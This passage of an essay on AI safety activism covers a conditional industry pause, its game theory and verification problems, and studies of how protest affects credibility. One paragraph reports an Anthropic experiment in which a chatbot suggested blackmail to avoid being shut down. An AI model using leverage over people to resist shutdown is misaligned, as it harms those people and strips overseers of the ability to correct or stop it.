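Accidents can also change decisions quickly. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A campaigner could answer that an accident does more good when people have already worked out what to ask for. That seems right, though researchers and officials can do this preparation as well as protesters.

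Short timelines are also an argument against protest, because movements take years to build. PauseAI replies that it has already done a meaningful share of the work on very little money. It also argues that an organised group of people worried about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety policy, even if a pause never came. This second argument is a better answer than citing attendance at one march, because it does not depend on winning a pause in time.

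Tao Roa Lin, commenting on Trazzi's funding request, argued that even a 5 per cent chance of everyone dying justifies significant risks. On this view, a protest could be worthwhile even if it would probably change nothing. But the same reasoning supports any action with a small chance of preventing disaster, so it is not evidence that a march has better odds than an interview, a research project or a meeting with an official. A bad choice among these also does more harm when time is short.

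What to do therefore depends on what seems least hopeless. Trazzi once divided people who worry about AI into three groups. The first think the race is nearly impossible to stop, so they try to make superintelligence safe. The second think safety is nearly impossible during a race, so they try to stop it. The third are unsure and want both efforts to have enough resources. Both efforts need people who understand the arguments, so there is still plenty of room for neutral commentary. For example, Trazzi raised the idea of a conditional pause in his interview with Elmore twenty months before he put it to Hassabis as a demand. Short timelines are a reason for some people with audiences to ask for decisions, but not for every interviewer to stop interviewing.

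### How a conditional pause would work

The demand has attracted people who dislike vaguer protests. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march because its goal was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he would have stayed away from a general protest against AI.

According to Stop The AI Race, Amodei said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. A two-company example shows why he might. The payoffs below are made up, and higher is better.

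| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither wants to pause alone. Anthropic has described its own position similarly, warning that if only one company stopped, rivals would race ahead (Pigman, 2026, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*).

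A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose A thinks B will pause with probability *p*. Pausing is then worth 3*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A does better by pausing if *p* is more than one half. A public promise from B can raise A's estimate above that level, and a promise from A can do the same for B.

If racing while the other company pauses is worth 4 instead of 2, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Both then race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the labs' situation. Promises alone won't solve it, because each company gains by promising to pause and then cheating, but inspections might. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and the other company then resumes racing, which leaves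 the cheat with 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from pausing if *q* is more than one third.

It is unclear which version is closer to reality. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view, because winning a race to build something you can't control may be worth very little. But the financial temptation is enormous. Axios estimates that the AI story underpins roughly 40 per cent of the stock market.

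Trazzi's demand helps distinguish the two cases. A company that refuses to stop even if every other company does is admitting it would rather continue alone. Acceptance is less informative, because a company that planned to cheat would accept too.

### What the promise leaves open

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote in a passage Sloan quotes that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so and the systems for checking existed. Trazzi does not count this as a commitment. A company that only expects to pause can change its mind without breaking a promise, so its rivals have less reason to rely on it. His own wording became stricter during 2026. In March, he asked chief executives for "statements on whether they would stop", and in July he asked them to commit to it. But Anthropic had already dropped an earlier commitment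 to pause, so even a formal promise is reliable only to the extent that breaking it would harm the company.

The demand also leaves the start and end of a pause unclear. Each company would stop if every other major lab "credibly does the same". If that means actually stopping, they could all make the promise and then wait for someone else to go first, so they would need to agree on a date. A commentary on Anthropic's proposal from the National University of Singapore raises the question of what alignment research would have to achieve before development could safely resume.

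Checking compliance is harder still. In the Business Insider essay, Trazzi asked DeepMind not to *release* another frontier model, but in his statement outside the office he asked it to stop *developing* them. A halt to releases would be easier to verify because releases are public, but it would not prevent the possibility he fears most, that AI could automate research inside a lab. Preventing that would require inspectors to detect training and research that companies can carry out in private.

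Every additional developer makes the condition harder to meet. If a company had six rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all six would stop is about 53 per cent. Trazzi's July demand included China, which closes a loophole but means that a single Chinese developer could release all the others from their promise by refusing to stop. Chinese companies may also doubt American motives. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai examined the commercial considerations behind Anthropic's proposal as well as its technical concerns.

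One of Grace's readers suggested that the United States could pause first and threaten to restart if China did not join, reasoning that China would not catch up completely during the negotiations. Whether it would catch up depends on the size of the American lead, and Axios reports that China's openly downloadable models are closing the gap.

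## What do media makers gain and lose by taking sides?

A media maker can take sides by stating an opinion, by choosing guests and framing a story so that one view seems stronger, or by campaigning for a demand. Trazzi has done all three. On The Inside View, he told guests what he thought and chose most of his subjects out of worry about existential risk, though he also argued with people who didn't share it. His film about SB 1047 favoured the bill mainly through what he cut. He later campaigned through the hunger strike and the marches.

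Open advocacy can mislead viewers less than selective editing does. Viewers who hear a host's opinion can allow for it, and they know that a march takes a side. It is much harder for them to allow for an objection that an editor has removed. Trazzi partly addressed this problem by publishing a forum post that listed the criticisms he had left out, but few people who watch a film read its director's forum posts.

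Choosing whom to interview is also a judgement. Trazzi interviewed Elmore for about two hours on The Inside View, and Daniel Filan, another interviewer in the field, had her on his podcast in 2023 to discuss the same subject. Filan says he aims to clarify how a guest understands a topic, and he asked Elmore about the costs and realistic downsides of a pause. Both men thought her view deserved a long hearing. But giving someone a hearing is a smaller commitment than wanting them to win, and a host can do it while still asking hard questions.

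### Can anyone be confident enough to protest?

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, explained his doubts about activism to Elmore in October 2023, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. jacobjacob had brought them together because he was unsure what to think of protests. Miles had attended Elmore's protest at Meta the month before. His sign read only "Careful Now", because he wasn't sure what else would fit on a sign that he could fully endorse. Shouting for a policy felt "almost dishonest" to him when he saw at least a 20 per cent chance that it would make things worse.

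Elmore answered that a slogan can be less specific without being less correct. "Pause AI" doesn't specify how a pause would work or how long it would last, but people can support a direction without being sure of the mechanism. She thought most listeners would take away something broader anyway, such as that AI is dangerous and that there is something they can support. Above all, she wanted developers to have to show that their systems were safe, so that others didn't have to prove those systems were dangerous.

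Miles's best argument was that campaigning can damage the campaigner's own thinking. He compared careful thinking to making semiconductors in a clean room. In his view, people who argue to win choose a phrase because it persuades, then forget why they chose it and start to believe it. They have a reason to sound more confident than they are, and then to actually become that confident. Once a position is part of their identity, noticing a mistake hurts more. Miles doubted that anyone could switch safely between this way of talking and the search for truth. Elmore thought that people could, and that Miles's circle was too afraid of contamination.

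Elmore's strongest point was that a community that never protests makes outsiders doubt that it is serious, because most people assume that anyone who knew of a threat to the whole world would be out on the streets. Trazzi later gave much the same reason for his hunger strike. But Elmore also admitted that even a simple message can be misunderstood. At Meta she had asked the company not to share its model weights, the files that let others run and modify a model. Some people misunderstood her, and someone on Twitter insinuated that she was racist for supposedly claiming that foreign companies couldn't build models as good as Meta's. She learned to leave out nuance that a hostile reader could twist, which makes sense as a defence but is also the kind of habit that worried Miles.

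By the end, Miles suspected that self-described rationalists were being irrational in their reluctance to consider advocacy, although he was "not completely sold". He accepted that a pause would be better than no pause, but he wasn't convinced that campaigning for one would improve the world. He wanted somebody to do it, but told Elmore, "None of this makes me want to actually do it." She didn't want him to change what he was doing either.

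They had more or less agreed to divide the work between them. That is harder for one person, and Trazzi has tried to be both interviewer and campaigner, though mostly at different times. Commenters on the dialogue disagreed about how far to simplify the message. One thought a cruder message would lose the support of machine-learning engineers, while another thought the movement would stay niche without one.

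### Guests, funders and audiences

Researchers at an AI company may stop accepting invitations from an interviewer who pickets it. Elmore told Miles that people stayed away from protests partly because they feared for their job prospects at the labs, though she had no idea how justified the fear was. Trazzi's career doesn't show whether protesting loses an interviewer guests, because he had stopped making regular podcast episodes about a year before he sat down outside DeepMind. Keeping access also has risks. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo warned that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

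A campaigner also has a position to defend. Trazzi has changed his demands several times, so he isn't tied to one wording. But in 2026 he moved from asking for statements to asking for commitments, and then for a pause imposed by the city. He asked for more each time, so these changes don't show how he would respond to evidence that a pause was a bad idea.

Money is another source of pressure. The Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for Trazzi's film, has since funded 30 AI safety content projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work. ControlAI, a British campaign group, also pays established creators because they can reach far more people than its own YouTube channel. All the videos on that channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration had 1.6 million.

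Trazzi was a fellow of the Frame Fellowship, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The fellowship is an eight-week programme for people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their content during the programme to AI's impact on society, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. This rule did not require them to take a particular position. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI in relation to work and jobs. Still, a creator who came to think that the dangers were overblown might reasonably worry about finding funding for their next video.

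Hank Green has kept more distance from his sponsor. His paid episode with ControlAI, made for his science show, drew 1.8 million views, but on his personal channel he has also run unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype, Senator Bernie Sanders, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI. Green leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, also questions people on his own side. In *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, he credits Elmore with raising uncomfortable truths, but objects to her psychoanalysing her opponents and asks whether she is alienating allies for little benefit.

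The desire for a larger audience can distort coverage even when a media maker has no sponsor and doesn't join protests. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

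### Does taking sides cost credibility?

One defence of open commitment is that it is more honest than pretending to have no opinion, but many newsrooms disagree. *On political activism by journalists* (2026), a conference paper in political theory, recalls that New York Times editors criticised Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Supreme Court, for joining a protest for abortion rights in 1989. Greenhouse presumably held her views before she marched, so her readers learned something true about her.

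However, honesty doesn't always win trust. Tandoc and Thomas's *Readers value objectivity over transparency* describes an online experiment in which 222 people rated objective articles as more credible than opinionated ones, and articles without transparency as more credible than those with it. The public also seems to distinguish advocacy from opinion. In Pew Research Center's *How do Americans think journalists should act?* (2025), about half of Americans accepted journalists advocating for the communities they cover, but fewer wanted them to express personal views.

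There is more evidence about scientists, most of it from climate research. In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested statements by a fictitious climate scientist on 1,235 Americans. According to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*, advocating specific policies mostly did not make the scientist less credible. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (2026), van Sebille, Weel and colleagues gave 996 Dutch readers either a neutral or an advocating text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers rated the advocating scientist slightly more credible overall, but those who cared little about climate change tended to rate him lower than the neutral one. Readers of the advocating text were no more likely to feel called to act. Few people have strong feelings about garden tiles, so this was a very easy test for advocacy.

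Protest is a harder test of credibility. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed each American participant profiles of two scientists, one an activist and one not. In the first experiment, with 491 people, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians. In the second, with 636, police had arrested the activist for trying to block a train.

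| Average rating | Non-activist | Activist |
|---|---|---|
| **Rallies:** competence, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.44 |
| **Arrest:** expertise, out of 7 | 6.24 | 5.42 |
| **Arrest:** credibility of findings, out of 10 | 8.15 | 6.71 |
| **Arrest:** trust in the scientist's field, out of 7 | 5.52 | 5.13 |

Rallies did the scientist very little harm, and participants agreed with the activist's message about as much as with the non-activist's. The arrest did more harm, but that comparison probably exaggerates the effect because the non-activist's profile also described teaching students and answering questions with evidence, which would make anyone look more expert.

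In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) found that a sample of 2,856 Americans considered a scientist who joined a protest no less credible than one who only endorsed it, even when the protest involved civil disobedience. But anyone who distrusts activists had reason to rate both as less credible. The researchers also found that a scientist's support or presence didn't make people more favourable to the protesters or their cause.

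Taking sides in party politics seems to be much more harmful. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, in *Politicized scientists*, asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics with different political leanings. Respondents rated neutral academics as the most credible, and credibility fell as the academics' political posts became stronger. The University of Bath's *Political posts on X could harm academics' credibility, new study finds* puts the drop in credibility at 39 per cent for strongly Republican academics and 11 per cent for strongly Democratic ones.

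The people who disagree may also stop listening. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* describes a 2023 experiment on the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines, while Biden supporters trusted it hardly any more than before. For someone who wants to persuade people on both sides, that loss outweighs the gain.

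*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which draws on a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, reports that people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists, but that politics had less influence on their views of AI scientists. Someone who marches against AI companies may therefore lose fewer viewers along party lines than a climate campaigner would.

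None of these experiments tested a podcaster or a hunger strike. Trazzi's marches most resemble the rallies, which suggests that he lost little credibility with the general public by marching. His personal standing probably won the marches few supporters, if even a scientist's presence at a protest doesn't win it any. An interviewer can bring a campaign an audience and some skill with a camera.

### The argument over a popular movement

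Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries about the credibility of the whole field. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published the month of Trazzi's hunger strike, he argued that AI safety had two political assets, genuine public support and respected experts, and that a popular movement would endanger both. He thought senators had voted down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was real. If safety groups had spent the previous months organising that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured.

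Leicht also expected that a popular movement would struggle to update its demands. AI policy has to change with the technology, but members tend to see changes to a movement's demands as betrayal. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would by then have been demanding something unworkable. To attract enough people, organisers would also have to bring in anger about jobs, inequality and technology companies, which could crowd out existential risk. Leicht later told a critic that he did not object to people getting involved of their own accord, only to building up their involvement strategically.

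His fear of guilt by association has some support. In the arrest experiment by Thürmer and colleagues, the activist's credibility fell, and so did trust in the scientist's whole field, though by much less. A conservative website has also made the charge of fakery, covering the September march in Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026). But staying off the streets offers little protection against such charges. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a label that applies as easily to think tanks as to marchers.

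Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Leicht's position was a kind of "anti-politics". McCoy argued that Congress will pass something on AI and that the organised groups that turn up will shape it. In McCoy's view, AI safety advocates can't match the industry's money, so they need allies among people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy thinks these problems share a cause, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering too much power. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to reach the subject by "side roads", talking to parents about their children and to neighbours about the data centre behind the school.

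*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper by Trippenbach and colleagues, supports them. It concludes that talking directly about extinction won't build the movement that AI safety needs, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and it reports that concern rises when the subject is a nearer harm such as losing a job. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years while campaigners were talking about it more, though this doesn't show that the campaigning caused the fall. Much of this evidence comes from one group of marketing specialists, the Seismic Foundation, which ran the survey and co-wrote the paper.

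Miles had noticed a problem with broad coalitions in 2023. If campaigners make one strong argument, opponents must answer it or ignore it, but if they make three, opponents can answer the weakest and appear to win. Leicht instead proposes separate groups, each speaking for its own members. His model is Encode, the youth organisation that backed SB 1047 and has also worked on laws against sexual images of children. McCoy and Leicht would therefore recruit many of the same people, but they disagree about whether those people should join a movement that also campaigns about extinction.

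Sherman's own career shows one danger of bringing broadcasters into such a movement. The Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement, then parted ways with him just over two weeks later. By then, Transformer reported, podcast clips had surfaced in which he described going to the AI labs to "burn them down" as the "proper reaction" to the race. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down. An independent host can apologise and carry on, but the center had to worry about how his words would reflect on its researchers and affect its dealings with lawmakers.

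The risk grew in April 2026, when police arrested a 20-year-old man over a Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but OpenAI's head of global affairs was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Careful wording gives opponents less to quote, but it can't prevent every such accusation.

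Trazzi's July march was a compromise between the two camps. He gathered 13 groups with different complaints behind a single demand, which kept existential risk from being dropped. But people who came because of a lost job or a nearby data centre were marching for a promise about frontier models, and the companies could keep that promise without solving either problem.
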